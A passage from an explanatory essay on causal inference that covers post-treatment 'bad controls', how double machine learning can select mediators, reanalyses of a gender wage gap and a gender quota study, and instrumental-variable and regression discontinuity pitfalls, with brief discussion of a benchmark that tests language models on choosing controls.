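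Asking the question before treatment still seems the better default for studying subgroups. It keeps the comparison random, so the estimate is valid at least for people who have been asked the question, whereas asking afterwards can leave the analyst comparing different kinds of people, as in the judge experiment. Ideally, the question would go in a separate survey some time earlier, if the budget allows. A researcher who needs only the overall effect can ask afterwards and leave the answers out of the analysis.

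### Groups defined by how people would respond

Some questions only apply to a group defined after treatment. Researchers can measure wages only among people who have jobs, and the friendliness of an email only if it was sent. They then have to specify whose effect they want to estimate, and the wage example has several possible answers.

| Comparison | Difference made by the degree |
|---|---|
| Employed people with and without the degree | $0 |
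| People who would work either way | $2 |
| Everyone, counting no job as $0 an hour | $4 |
| People who would work if they had the degree, counting no job as $0 an hour | $5 |

The $2 is an effect within a *principal stratum*, a group of people who share the same pair of potential values of the post-treatment variable. Here, those values are employment status with the degree and employment status without it. The treatment cannot move anyone between strata, so comparisons within a stratum are fair. But nobody can observe both values for the same person, so we cannot tell whether an employed graduate would have found work without the degree.

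*Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups* (Joffe, Small and Hsu, 2007) uses an invented example to show how badly the observed groups can mislead. In the example, aggressive treatment of high blood pressure prevents kidney failure in some patients but doesn't change anyone's risk of a heart attack. Yet among patients whose kidneys fail, 30% of the treated have heart attacks, compared with 24% of the untreated. The rates differ because the treated group contains only the sickest patients, whose kidneys would have failed regardless, while the untreated group also includes healthier patients whom the treatment would have saved from kidney failure.

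Coppock applies the same idea to a real audit, in which White, Nathan and Faller emailed election officials with a question about voter identification. Officials answered 70.5% of emails from senders with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from senders with Latino names. Among the replies, those to Latino names were 3.5 points less likely to be friendly, a difference that was not statistically significant. Coppock tries three ways to do better:

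- **Bounds.** For officials who would reply to either name, the effect on friendliness lies between −66 and +65 points. This needs few assumptions and says almost nothing.
- **Matched pairs.** The study had paired similar officials. In the 719 pairs where both replied, the difference was about −5.5 points. This assumes that each of them would also have answered the other name, which nobody can check.
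- **A new outcome.** If an email never sent counts as "not friendly", every official has an outcome, and the effect is about −6 points and statistically significant. The price is that the number now mixes not replying with replying coldly.

The new outcome is the easiest of the three to defend, because it keeps the full randomised sample, though it changes the question.

Joffe and colleagues describe another option that suits someone who has to make a decision. A doctor cannot know whose kidneys will fail, but can use records from before treatment to find patients with, say, at least an 80% chance of kidney failure if treated, and estimate the treatment's effect on them. The doctor can identify this high-risk group in time to act, but it is not the same as the group whose kidneys actually fail.

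The last row of the wage table is an example of what Hazlett and colleagues call the treatment-reactive average causal effect, the effect among people who would respond in a given way if treated. If p is the share of such people, then

overall effect = p × (effect among them) + (1 − p) × (effect among everyone else)

In the wage example, p is 0.8 and the degree does nothing for everyone else, so $4 = 0.8 × $5. A randomised experiment provides the overall effect and p. The researcher then chooses a plausible range for the effect among everyone else and uses the equation to calculate the corresponding range for the group whose share is p.

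Hazlett and colleagues try this on a community policing programme in Monrovia, Liberia. Across 93 communities, assignment to the programme reduced mob violence by an average of 0.23 reported incidents. They wanted the effect in communities where the programme would lead to a working neighbourhood watch, which they judged by whether more than 20% of surveyed residents knew of one. If the programme had no effect in the other communities, the reduction in these would be 0.59. Without that assumption, they calculate that the reduction could be at most 0.438. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that the programme also reduced violence in communities without a working watch, though sampling error could explain the conflict in a study of this size.

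## Double machine learning and the gender wage gap: an algorithm that selects bad controls

Researchers chose the bad controls in the political science articles that Montgomery and colleagues checked, but an algorithm can choose them too. Double machine learning is a popular way to pick a few controls from a long list of candidates. It solves a real problem with this kind of selection, but it picks candidates that predict the treatment or the outcome, and post-treatment variables often predict both.

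### Double selection in three steps

Suppose the job-training file has 300 columns on 500 people, and most of the columns have nothing to do with enrolment or pay. A regression that includes all 300 would give a very imprecise estimate. The *lasso* is a regression that penalises large coefficients, which shrinks all of them and sets many to exactly zero. An analyst can use it to select variables by keeping those with nonzero coefficients.

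Running a lasso of earnings on the candidates and controlling only for the variables it selects can miss important confounders. Suppose each unit of some variable adds only 0.1 to earnings, too little for the lasso to pick up, but trained people average two more units than untrained people. Leaving that variable out biases the estimate by 0.2.

Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, addressed this problem with a method now called double selection:

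1. Run a lasso of the outcome on the candidates and note which ones it selects.
2. Run a lasso of the treatment on the candidates and note which ones it selects.
3. Run an ordinary regression of the outcome on the treatment and every variable selected in step 1 or step 2.

Step 2 catches the variable in the example. If neither lasso selects a confounder, that confounder is probably only weakly related to the treatment and to the outcome, so the bias from leaving it out is roughly the product of two small numbers.

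The method works well on the toy cars from Amazon. When Chernozhukov and colleagues controlled only for category, the price coefficient was 0.005, so price seemed unrelated to sales. They then gave the method 11,546 candidate variables built from each car's brand, category and dimensions, more than the number of cars. Double selection gave a coefficient of −0.074, with a confidence interval from −0.111 to −0.037, so a 10% higher price goes with about 0.7% lower sales, measured using Amazon's rankings.

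In 2018 Victor Chernozhukov and six co-authors generalised the idea into double machine learning, which can replace the lasso with random forests, neural networks or other prediction methods. The method also fits the prediction models on one part of the data and estimates the effect on another, then swaps the parts.

### Why the rule favours post-treatment variables

Step 2 selects variables that are related to the treatment. These can be confounders, which affect who gets treated, or mediators, which the treatment affects, and the lasso cannot distinguish between them.

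In the first case of the training simulation, months employed has a correlation of 0.33 with training and 0.79 with earnings. With 1,000 people, an unrelated variable would typically have a correlation of about 0.03 by chance. Either lasso would therefore select months employed, and the final regression would give an estimate of 0.5 when the true total effect is 1.5.

Step 2 is especially unhelpful in that example because a lottery assigned the training. Anything that precedes a lottery can be related to its result only by chance, so any variable that step 2 selects is either a fluke or post-treatment. An analyst with experimental data could therefore treat selection in step 2 as a sign that a variable may be post-treatment. This doesn't work with observational data, because step 2 also selects real confounders.

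### One bad control among a hundred candidates

Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021), in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, a paper they revised in 2023, measured the bias in simulations. Each simulated data set had 1,000 observations and 100 candidate controls. In the main version, ten candidates were related to the treatment and the outcome, and the other 90 were noise. The treatment's direct effect was 1. They ran double selection on 10,000 data sets for each of four causal graphs:

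- **Good control.** The candidates affect both the treatment and the outcome.
- **Mediator.** The treatment affects the candidates, which affect the outcome.
- **Confounded mediator.** The same, except that something unmeasured also affects both the candidates and the outcome.
- **M-graph.** The candidates affect nothing. One unmeasured variable affects them and the treatment, and another affects them and the outcome.

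The table gives the average bias, measured against the direct effect of 1, as the number of related candidates varies.

| Related candidates | Good control | Mediator | Confounded mediator | M-graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.134 | −0.054 |
| 5 | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.401 | −0.105 |
| 10 | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.534 | −0.120 |
| 20 | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.641 | −0.128 |
| 50 | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.728 | −0.134 |

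Double selection works as intended when the candidates are good controls. When they include ten confounded mediators, it misses more than half of the effect, and even one among a hundred candidates makes it miss 13%.

The bias of −0.134 is the same collider bias as in the training simulation, and the same formula, −adk, reproduces it. The treatment changes the mediator by a = 0.8, and the product of the unmeasured variable's effects on the mediator and the outcome is 0.2. If those two effects are equal, the formula gives −0.8 × 0.2/1.2 = −0.133.

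The formula also explains why controlling for more mediators of the same kind increases the bias, though it might look like a more thorough analysis. If the mediators share one hidden cause but each has its own noise, averaging ten of them cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.1, and the bias becomes −0.8 × 0.2/0.3 = −0.533. When an untreated person has the same mediator values as a treated one, a difference in the hidden cause or the noise must offset the treatment's effect on the mediators. With less noise, the hidden cause has to offset more of that effect.

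Double selection also loses its advantage over the simpler method that skips step 2. In the M-graph with ten related candidates, the two methods have almost the same bias, −0.120 and −0.119, although the simpler one typically selects only five of the bad controls and double selection selects all ten. Hünermund and colleagues found similar patterns when they replaced the lasso with boosting, another prediction method, so the problem isn't specific to the lasso.

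### No bias, but a different effect

The mediator column looks almost as good as the good-control column only because the table measures bias relative to the direct effect. In the simulation, each mediator adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the treatment's total effect, so ten of them raise it from 1 to 2.6. An analyst who wanted the total effect and reported the method's estimate of 1 would be wrong by 1.6, a much larger error than any in the table. Regressing the outcome on the treatment alone would have estimated the total effect correctly.

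### The M-graph: a bad control that precedes the treatment

The M-graph is named for its shape when drawn with the two unmeasured variables at the top. Suppose the training file records who went to a job fair held next door to the training office the year before the course. People who live near the office are more likely to have gone to the fair and to enrol in the course. Ambitious people are also more likely to have gone, and they earn more. Assume that the fair got nobody a job, that living near the office doesn't affect pay and that ambition doesn't affect enrolment.

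The correct adjustment set is then empty. Controlling for fair attendance would make the estimate too low. Among people who went to the fair, those from far away tend to be more ambitious, since they made the trip. Trained people more often live nearby, so the comparison sets them against more ambitious untrained people. Double selection would tend to pick fair attendance because it predicts both enrolment and earnings. Removing every post-treatment variable from the list would not prevent this mistake, because attendance comes before treatment.

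Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that the M-graph depends on the two hidden causes being exactly unrelated. The estimate would be biased with or without the control if ambitious people tended to live near the office, or if the fair did get people jobs, which would make it a confounder as well as a collider. Some researchers argue that collider bias is usually smaller than confounding bias, so analysts should include variables like this when in doubt. Others want analysts to compare the two biases case by case.

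Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest controlling for a pre-treatment variable only if it affects the treatment, the outcome or both, possibly through other variables. That seems a sensible default, and it would exclude the job fair as first described. Post-treatment variables still deserve more attention than M-graph variables, because confounded mediators caused more bias in all nine of the main settings that Hünermund and colleagues tried. An analyst can also often tell from a variable's timing or purpose that the treatment could have changed it.

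### Marital status and the wage gap

Hünermund and colleagues then used real data from a study of American wages by the economists Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn. Blau and Kahn had estimated the gap between men's and women's pay in six waves of a long-running household survey, controlling for 50 variables such as education, experience, occupation, industry and union membership. They left out marital status and number of children because they thought these were "likely to be endogenous with respect to women's labor-force decisions", meaning that they may depend on the same things as women's decisions about work.

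In this analysis the "treatment" is being a woman, and the outcome is the logarithm of wages. Hünermund and colleagues ran an ordinary regression with the original controls, then double selection with those controls and their interactions as candidates, and then double selection again with marital status and its interactions added. The table gives the coefficient on being a woman and the percentage gap it implies.

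| Survey year | Ordinary regression | Double selection | Double selection with marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | −0.249 (22.0%) | −0.268 (23.5%) | −0.270 (23.7%) |
| 1990 | −0.137 (12.8%) | −0.139 (13.0%) | −0.154 (14.3%) |
| 1999 | −0.158 (14.6%) | −0.158 (14.6%) | −0.173 (15.9%) |
| 2007 | −0.168 (15.5%) | −0.164 (15.1%) | −0.190 (17.3%) |
| 2009 | −0.157 (14.5%) | −0.157 (14.5%) | −0.179 (16.4%) |
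| 2011 | −0.145 (13.5%) | −0.136 (12.7%) | −0.163 (15.0%) |

The algorithm selected marital status in all six years. With marital status included, the estimated gap is on average 10.6% larger than in the ordinary regression, or about 1.6 percentage points. Double selection without marital status is a fairer comparison, because only the list of candidate controls differs. Against that baseline, the average increase is nearly the same, 10.8%, but the yearly increase ranges from under 1% in 1981 to 18% in 2011.

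These changes are modest, and most are no larger than the standard errors in the last column, which are about 0.02. However, the estimates come from the same people, so their errors are partly correlated. A benchmark that accepts any number near its reference answer could easily pass the version with marital status.

The way Hünermund and colleagues measured marital status may explain part of the shift. They counted a woman as married if the survey recorded her as a "legally married wife", but the survey listed men as household heads by default, which suggests that the variable is zero for every man. If so, a value of one would almost certainly mean that the person is a woman, and a lasso that predicts gender would select the variable almost automatically. The coefficient on being a woman would then compare men only with women who are not recorded as wives.

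### What the wage example can and cannot establish

Nobody knows the true effect, so the 10.6% measures how sensitive the estimate is to adding marital status to the candidate controls. It measures bias only if the model without marital status is correct. Hünermund and colleagues think it plausible that marital status is a confounded mediator, with unmeasured traits affecting both marriage and wages. This is an assumption, and Blau and Kahn did not specify the source of the problem they suspected.

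The reference model has a similar weakness because it controls for occupation, industry and union membership, and a person's gender can affect all three, for instance through discrimination in hiring. By the standard applied to marital status, these are post-treatment variables too, and almost anything else a survey records about an adult's working life could be one.

The estimand determines whether education and occupation belong in the regression. Chernozhukov and colleagues report that economists disagree about this, and that some reject wage regressions with such controls and prefer the plain difference in average pay. They work through a simple linear model in which discrimination affects both pay and access to education and occupations. In that model, controlling for education and occupation recovers the discrimination in pay among equally qualified people. The plain difference also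 includes the effects of unequal access to qualifications and jobs, and of any difference in the jobs that men and women prefer.

Both are reasonable to estimate, but the first, like the direct effect of job training, can be estimated validly only if no unmeasured variable affects both qualifications and pay. A grader therefore can't mark occupation as a good or bad control in a wage study unless the question specifies which gap to estimate.

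The data also contain wages only for people with jobs, so the analysis conditions on employment. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest looking at a group in which almost everyone works, such as highly educated, unmarried people. That reduces one selection problem, but if marital status is a collider, restricting the sample to unmarried people creates another.

### The reply that the method assumes valid candidates

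Defenders of double machine learning can reply that this criticism is misdirected, because the method assumes that treatment is as good as random once the analyst has controlled for the candidate controls. Belloni and colleagues designed it to give reliable confidence intervals when the lasso selects imperfectly from such a list, for example by missing a few weak confounders. They did not design it to test whether the list was valid.

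The reply is correct, and Hünermund and colleagues accept the premise. They object to researchers who include hundreds of candidates to make the assumption more believable. That reasoning is circular, because the assumption must be true before the method starts. A longer list is more likely to contain the confounders that matter, but also more likely to contain a bad control. If each candidate independently had a 1% chance of being bad, a list of 100 would have a 63% chance of containing at least one bad control.

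Hünermund and colleagues note that the guide to hdm, a software package for double machine learning, presents automated variable selection as a main application. In *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning*, Fuhr, Berens and Papies (2024) tested the method in many simulations and concluded that it still depends on the researcher's knowledge of the causal structure and is "no automatic remedy" for bad controls. They found that its main strength is adjusting for confounders whose effects are nonlinear and of unknown form.

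Fuhr and colleagues also reviewed 36 published applications and found only one with more original variables than observations, a study of 28 countries with 29 variables. In most studies, the very long lists of candidates come from squares, interactions and other transformations, so analysts have far fewer variables to check than there are candidates on the list. The 50 controls in the wage study have 1,225 pairwise interactions, but an analyst who has established that the 50 are valid together doesn't need to check the interactions, which contain no new information. It seems best to check the original variables first, then use the algorithm only to decide how the approved ones should enter the model.

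### Can another algorithm screen the candidates?

Hünermund and colleagues suggest *causal discovery* as a possible alternative. These algorithms infer the arrows in a causal graph from which variables are independent of which others. Different graphs can imply the same pattern of independence, so the data usually narrow the set of possible graphs but don't identify a single one.

A recent example is the LCS algorithm in *Local Covariate Selection for Average Causal Effect Estimation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Most earlier algorithms of this kind required the user to remove post-treatment variables first, but LCS allows them among the candidates. It starts from the treatment's *Markov blanket*, the smallest set of measured variables that predicts the treatment as well as all the others combined with it. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect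 Estimation* (Garcez Vicente, van Seeventer and Salehkaleybar, 2026) warns that a Markov blanket is not itself an adjustment set, because it can include colliders and descendants of the treatment. LCS therefore excludes any variable that might be a descendant of the treatment, then tests sets made from the rest.

The main test makes clever use of collider bias. Suppose that distance from the training office affects who enrols but has no other connection with pay, and that the analyst wants to know whether controlling for earlier earnings is enough. Among people with the same earlier earnings, distance should still predict later earnings, because it affects who gets trained. Once the analyst also controls for training, that association should disappear. If an unmeasured confounder remained, controlling for training would open the path

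distance → training ← confounder → later earnings

and distance would still predict earnings. An association that disappears is therefore evidence that the adjustment set is valid.

When no test applies, LCS reports that it cannot determine the effect. This would happen if it were given only training, months employed and earnings from the simulation, because each pair of these variables is associated whether or not the analyst controls for the third. Someone who knows about the lottery, however, can estimate the total effect immediately.

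Liu and colleagues prove that LCS finds a valid set whenever the pattern of independence is enough to identify one. The proof assumes perfect independence tests, no feedback loops, and *faithfulness*, which means that variables never look independent merely because two effects cancel out. Real tests make errors, and with a small sample they easily miss a weak arrow.

The test of LCS most relevant to bad controls used records of 4,642 births in Pennsylvania. Liu and colleagues took 23 standard covariates, added one variable affected by the mother's smoking, and estimated the effect of smoking on birth weight. LCS came closest to the reference range, a reduction of 200 to 250 grams. This is encouraging, but the range comes from earlier observational estimates, and the test included only one planted bad control.

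Liu and colleagues also tested LCS on job-training data for which a randomised experiment had put the effect at $886. LCS estimated $855. Three algorithms that assume all candidate controls are pre-treatment gave $683, $931 and $989, while LDP, another algorithm that allows post-treatment candidates, gave −$13,598. The standard covariates in this data, such as age, schooling and earlier earnings, all precede the programme, so the result is weak evidence that LCS can screen out bad controls. They scored only the final estimate, which can be accurate even with wrong controls if their errors cancel. The LDP result is a better reason for caution, since a user without the experiment would have had no benchmark to check it against.

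Other recent methods leave the causal screening to the analyst:

- Garcez Vicente and colleagues prove that an existing selection algorithm still works when variables affect each other in loops, as health and income may. But they assume that every candidate is pre-treatment, so their method doesn't cover the case LCS was built for.
- Kwon and Steiner (2026), in *Covariate Selection for Doubly Robust Double/debiased Machine Learning Estimators for Causal Inference*, use all the variables selected by either lasso in both the treatment model and the outcome model. This removed more confounding bias in simulations where every candidate was a true confounder. If the list contained a bad control, the same step would put it into both models as soon as either lasso selected it.
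- *Practically Effective Adjustment Variable Selection in Causal Inference* (2025) combines a causal graph with correlations in the data to choose among adjustment variables, which helps when data are scarce. It needs the graph as a starting point.

For now, causal discovery is more useful as a check on the analyst's examination of the candidates than as a replacement for it. If LCS excludes a variable that the analyst had approved, the analyst has good reason to look at it again. If LCS returns no answer, the analyst is no worse off.

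An analyst who has been correctly warned about a variable must still decide what to do with it. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, study designs that compare changes over time in treated and untreated groups. Sometimes the two groups would have followed the same trend only after adjustment for a variable that the treatment also changes. Occupation might be such a variable in a study of how losing a job affects earnings. Dropping it from the analysis can then bias the comparison. Caetano and colleagues give conditions under which researchers can instead control for the variable's value before the treatment. They also develop double machine learning estimators for cases where the analyst can predict, from other information, how the variable would have changed without the treatment.

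## The gender quota study: how timing hides the error in panel data and instrumental-variable designs

Post-treatment controls are harder to spot in studies that follow the same units for many years, because each control has values from both before and after the treatment. A column such as foreign aid can be a legitimate control in some rows and a post-treatment variable in others.

Clayton and Zetterberg (2018) asked in *Quota Shocks* whether electoral gender quotas change how governments spend money. These quotas reserve parliamentary seats for women or require parties to nominate female candidates. The data covers 139 countries from 1995 to 2012, with one row per country per year and 2,227 rows in all. The main outcome is public-health spending as a share of the government's budget, which averages 10.8%.

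The study uses *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in countries that adopted a quota with the change over the same years in countries that didn't. If health's share rises by three points in the first group and two in the second, the estimated effect is one point. This relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that without quotas the two groups would have changed by the same amount on average. Since countries adopted quotas in different years, Clayton and Zetterberg used a two-way fixed effects regression, which has a separate intercept for each country and for each year. *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (Chiu, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found this model or a close variant in 64 of 102 political science articles that used panel data with a yes-or-no treatment.

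Adopting a quota raised health's share of the budget by an estimated 0.72 points, with a standard error of 0.35.

### Women's seats and the lagged controls

Quotas exist to raise women's share of seats, but an analyst looking for controls might well pick that share because it differs between countries and plausibly predicts health spending. At the first election under a quota, it rose by 9.9 percentage points on average, from 10.9%. Clayton and Zetterberg also found that adoption raised health spending by 1.16 points in countries where women gained more seats than average, and by only 0.26 points in the others. The difference between those estimates could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that quotas work by bringing women into parliament.

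Controlling for women's share would remove that part of the effect and could add collider bias. Some countries elect many women without a quota because voters favour equality, and those voters may also want more health spending. Among countries with the same share of women, the ones with quotas would tend to have fewer such voters.

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tests language models with questions drawn from published studies and textbooks. Its reference answer for the quota study requires five other controls, and the model tested on the quota questions failed because it used none of them. The five are whether a left-wing party governed (leftlag), whether the country was a democracy (demlag), and the logarithms of its foreign aid (lnODAlag), oil income (lnOillag) and trade (lnTradelag). The ending "lag" means that each value comes from the previous year. Clayton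 and Zetterberg chose their controls because earlier research suggested they could affect both spending and the adoption of quotas.

### What a one-year lag does

Researchers often lag a control so that the outcome can't have affected it. This year's health budget, for example, can't have changed last year's aid. But the treatment can still affect a lagged control.

Angola first used its quota in 2008, when women's share of seats rose from 9.5% to 37.3%. Lagging that share by one year only postpones the problem by a year, because the row for 2008 then contains 9.5% but the row for 2009 contains 37.3%.

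In general, if a country's treatment starts in year G, a control lagged by L years comes from before the treatment only in rows where

year − L < G

With a one-year lag (L = 1), a control's value predates treatment only in the first treated year. A country that adopted a quota in 2000 has 13 treated years in data ending in 2012, and in 12 of them the previous year's value is already post-treatment. For a country treated five years ago, the analyst would need a lag of at least six years.

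Controlling for the previous year's aid may bias the estimate even in the first treated year. Caetano and colleagues assume *no anticipation*, meaning that the treatment changes neither the outcome nor the control before it starts. But countries typically hold their first election under a quota a year or more after adopting it. If the treatment is defined as that election, the previous year's aid may already reflect donors' reaction to the new law.

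### Two countries over four years

Suppose country A adopts a quota at the start of year 3 and country B never does. The quota immediately adds one point to the share of A's budget spent on health. It also attracts foreign aid, and each extra point of aid adds another point to that share a year later. Both countries received 4 points of aid in the year before the table starts.

| Year | Aid, A | Aid, B | Health share, A | Health share, B | Gap in health share |
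|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 (quota in A) | 5 | 4 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 (quota in A) | 6 | 4 | 15 | 11 | 4 |

The quota's true effect is 1 in year 3 and 2 in year 4, an average of 1.5. The estimate from a two-way fixed effects regression on these eight observations depends on the control.

| Control | Estimated effect of the quota |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
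| This year's aid | 0 |
| Last year's aid | 1.0 |

The gap in health's share always equals 2 plus the gap in this year's aid, so a regression that controls for this year's aid estimates that the quota has no effect. Last year's aid differs between the countries only in year 4, when the health gap grows from 3 to 4. A regression that controls for last year's aid attributes that extra point to aid, although the quota brought the aid in. Lagging aid therefore reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Both wrong regressions fit the data perfectly, while the correct one does not.

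The usual fix is to control for *baseline* aid, the last value before the quota. Both countries received 4 in year 2, so they match on baseline aid, and comparing them gives the correct 1.5.

Adding baseline aid to the regression as an ordinary column would have no effect, however, because it never changes within a country and the country's intercept absorbs it. The analyst has to match countries on baseline aid, or allow countries with different baselines to follow different trends. Caetano and Callaway (2024), in *Difference-in-Differences when Parallel Trends Holds Conditional on Covariates*, point out that two-way fixed effects adjusts only for changes in a control. It treats two American states as comparable if their populations grew by the same amount, even if one is far larger. In their review of 25 empirical papers, 15 entered controls this way, two used baseline values and one did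 both.

A control can vary over time without being changed by the treatment. *Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024) gives age and smoking status as examples of time-varying controls, and a policy could change smoking status but not age.

### When baseline values are enough

The baseline fix can fail too. Caetano and colleagues show that it works if parallel trends holds after adjusting for the control's baseline value and the value it would later have had without treatment, and if either of these conditions is also true:

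- Without the treatment, the control would have developed in the same way in treated and untreated units that had the same baseline value and other characteristics.
- Once the analyst knows the baseline value and those characteristics, the control's later value says nothing more about how the outcome would have changed without the treatment.

Both could fail for quotas. Clayton and Zetterberg note that countries often adopt quotas after a conflict, as part of wider reforms. A country coming out of a war might see trade and aid recover with or without a quota, so a peaceful country with the same baseline aid would be a poor guide to what would have happened without one. If later aid also affects health spending, controlling for baseline aid isn't enough.

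If the data record which countries had recently been at war, the method that Caetano and colleagues propose can use that information:

1. Use countries without quotas to learn how health spending changes with baseline aid and later aid.
2. Use countries without quotas that had the same baseline aid and the same recent history of war to predict how aid would have developed in the quota countries.
3. Combine the two to predict how health spending would have changed in the quota countries, and subtract that from the actual change.

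Caetano and colleagues applied their methods to workers who lost their jobs, using an occupation score as the control. Losing a job lowered the score, confirming that it was post-treatment. Their estimates of the effect on earnings were roughly 30% smaller than those from regressions that either included the score directly or left it out, so an analyst who ran only those two regressions would have missed the difference.

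### Does the reference answer pass the test?

Sawarni and colleagues define the required controls as pre-treatment variables. The five lagged controls don't meet that definition by date, because in most of a quota country's treated years their values come from after adoption. Controlling for them is an error if the quotas changed those values. Neither the study nor the benchmark settles whether they did, so what follows is analysis, not a reported finding.

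Oil income seems the safest control, because it depends mainly on geology and world prices. Trade is probably safe too. Aid is more doubtful, because donors who press for quotas may reward countries that adopt them. Left-wing government is also doubtful, though it may well affect whether a country adopts a quota. A government elected in 2008 can't have caused a quota adopted in 2000, but the quota could have influenced that election, particularly where parties adopted quotas voluntarily to attract women's votes.

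In the published regression, controlling for aid and left-wing government appears to hide little of the quota's effect. Adding a control changes the quota coefficient by the control's own coefficient multiplied by the difference in the control associated with having a quota, holding the other variables fixed. The coefficient on the logarithm of aid is 0.065. If quotas had doubled aid, its logarithm would have risen by 0.69, and controlling for it would have moved the estimate by about 0.045 points, compared with an estimated effect of 0.72. The coefficient on left-wing government is 0.037, so even if every quota had put the left in power, the estimate would have moved by less than 0.04. Both coefficients are imprecise, particularly the one for left-wing government.

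The reference set therefore looks defensible as a list of likely confounders, but not as a list of pre-treatment variables. An analyst who followed the advice in the difference-in-differences literature would add columns for each country's pre-quota values, and a grader looking for the names of the five lagged variables might count those controls as missing.

### A control can come before the treatment and still be too late

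In studies that use an instrumental variable, controls need to predate the instrument, not just the treatment. An *instrument* is something that shifts the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and is unrelated to the outcome's unmeasured causes. To estimate the treatment's effect, the analyst divides the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the treatment. A control that the instrument has changed can bias this estimate, even if the control came before the treatment.

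*A Cautionary Tale About Control Variables in IV Estimation* (Deuchert and Huber, 2017) uses the American draft lottery during the Vietnam War to demonstrate the problem. The lottery gave each birth date a number, and the army called men with low numbers first. Until 1971 men could avoid the draft by going to college, so some researchers have used draft risk as an instrument for education, for example to estimate how college affects smoking. But draft risk also put men in the army, where cigarettes were cheap and smoking was common. Those researchers controlled for veteran status to remove the army's effect on smoking.

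Veteran status, however, depends on both the lottery and a man's ambitions. In a survey of men who were in tenth grade in 1966, a low lottery number raised the chance of serving by 33 percentage points among men without a college deferment, but by only 12 points among men with one. A man who drew a low number and didn't serve was therefore more likely to be set on college. Controlling for veteran status makes the lottery look related to ambition, although the draw was largely random.

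| Characteristic | Difference between men with low and high numbers | Same difference, controlling for veteran status |
|---|---|---|
| Planned in 1966 to go to college | 4 points | 7 points |
| Was a student in 1970 | 2 points | 7 points |
| Had a college deferment in 1970 | 0 points | 6 points |

Only two of the differences in the last column are statistically significant, and only at the 10% level, but the change between columns is significant in all three rows. The college plans are the clearest evidence, because the men reported them years before their lottery.

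Leaving out veteran status doesn't solve the problem, since the lottery then affects smoking through the army as well as through college. Controlling for veteran status would work only if nothing unmeasured affected both military service and the outcome. Deuchert and Huber think this is unlikely and conclude that the lottery alone can't identify the effect of education.

Dividing by the instrument's effect on the treatment can also magnify a small error. In this survey, men with low numbers averaged only 0.12 more years of schooling than the others. If the imbalance in ambition distorted the lottery's effect on yearly earnings by $50, dividing by 0.12 would turn that into an error of more than $400 per year of schooling.

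Glynn, Rueda and Schuessler (2024), in *Post-Instrument Bias in Linear Models*, derive formulas for the bias of the instrumental-variable estimate with and without such a control, and of an ordinary regression that doesn't use the instrument. Sometimes the formulas show that the true effect lies between two of the estimates, so the analyst can report a range. Like Rosenbaum's advice on stand-ins, this method requires the analyst to recognise the problem first.

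The treatment itself can play the same role. *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection* (Elwert and Segarra, 2020) examines analyses that use an instrument but also condition on the treatment, for instance by keeping only some of the treated cases. Judea Pearl's 2000 definition of an instrument explicitly ruled this out, but the practice remains common.

Deuchert and Huber observe that many instrumental-variable studies pay little attention to when researchers measured the controls. Checking that a control predates the treatment isn't enough, because it must also predate the instrument. Suppose a study uses the draft lottery as an instrument for attending college. If a man served in the army in 1971 and started college in 1974, his veteran status came before the treatment but after the lottery.

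### Regression discontinuity and a useful check

A *regression discontinuity* design uses a cutoff that decides who gets the treatment. For example, researchers can estimate the advantage of holding office by comparing candidates who narrowly won an election with candidates who narrowly lost. The two groups should be alike, so the analyst doesn't need controls to remove bias and adds them only to make the estimate more precise.

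*A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) recommends including only predetermined covariates, because including a post-treatment covariate changes the quantity the analyst is estimating. *Generic Covariate Adjustment for Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) defines a predetermined covariate as one that would have the same value with or without the treatment. If the treatment is winning an election, a candidate's vote share in the previous election is predetermined, but money raised for the next election is not, because winning attracts donors.

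This design also offers a test, because the average of a predetermined covariate shouldn't jump at the cutoff if the design is valid. A jump means either that the treatment changed the covariate or that the groups already differed, perhaps because some candidates manipulated the count. Adding the covariate as a control doesn't repair the design in either case. Finding no jump is weaker evidence, as it is when experimenters find no effect on the number of people they excluded.

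An analyst who suspects that quotas attract aid can run the difference-in-differences analysis on the quota data with aid as the outcome, much as Caetano and colleagues did with the occupation score. This assumes parallel trends for aid as well, but it would give better evidence than the "lag" in the column's name.

### Data files that invite the mistake

In a country-by-year file, the year column records only when each row's outcome occurred. To find out whether a control is post-treatment, the analyst must work out when each country's quota began and compare that with the year the control was measured. A name like lnODAlag shows only that the control was measured before the row's year, which may still be after the quota began.

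Files with one row per person often have no dates. In a sample question from Sawarni and colleagues, the treatment is voting in November 2007 and the outcome is voting in January 2008. They give "Binary indicator for voting (0/1)" as a sample description of the column "voted", without saying which election it refers to. Such a file may also have no earlier value to use as a baseline, so an analyst who recognises a post-treatment control may have nothing to replace it with.

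Benchmark writers have a reason to leave timing vague. Sawarni and colleagues used AI to draft the column descriptions, and then to check the questions and descriptions for information that could reveal the answers. A note saying "measured after the quota took effect" would nearly reveal one, but a careful analyst needs that information. Without it, a wrong choice of controls may show only that the system guessed a date wrong.

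A method like double selection will tend to control for a country's health spending the year before, because that is usually the best predictor of its current health spending. From the second treated year onward, the previous year's figure includes the quota's effect. If the gap between the two countries in the example was also 2 in the year before the table starts, controlling for last year's health share gives an estimate of 1.0, the same wrong answer as controlling for last year's aid.

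## CausalReasoningBenchmark: grading the adjustment set separately from the estimate

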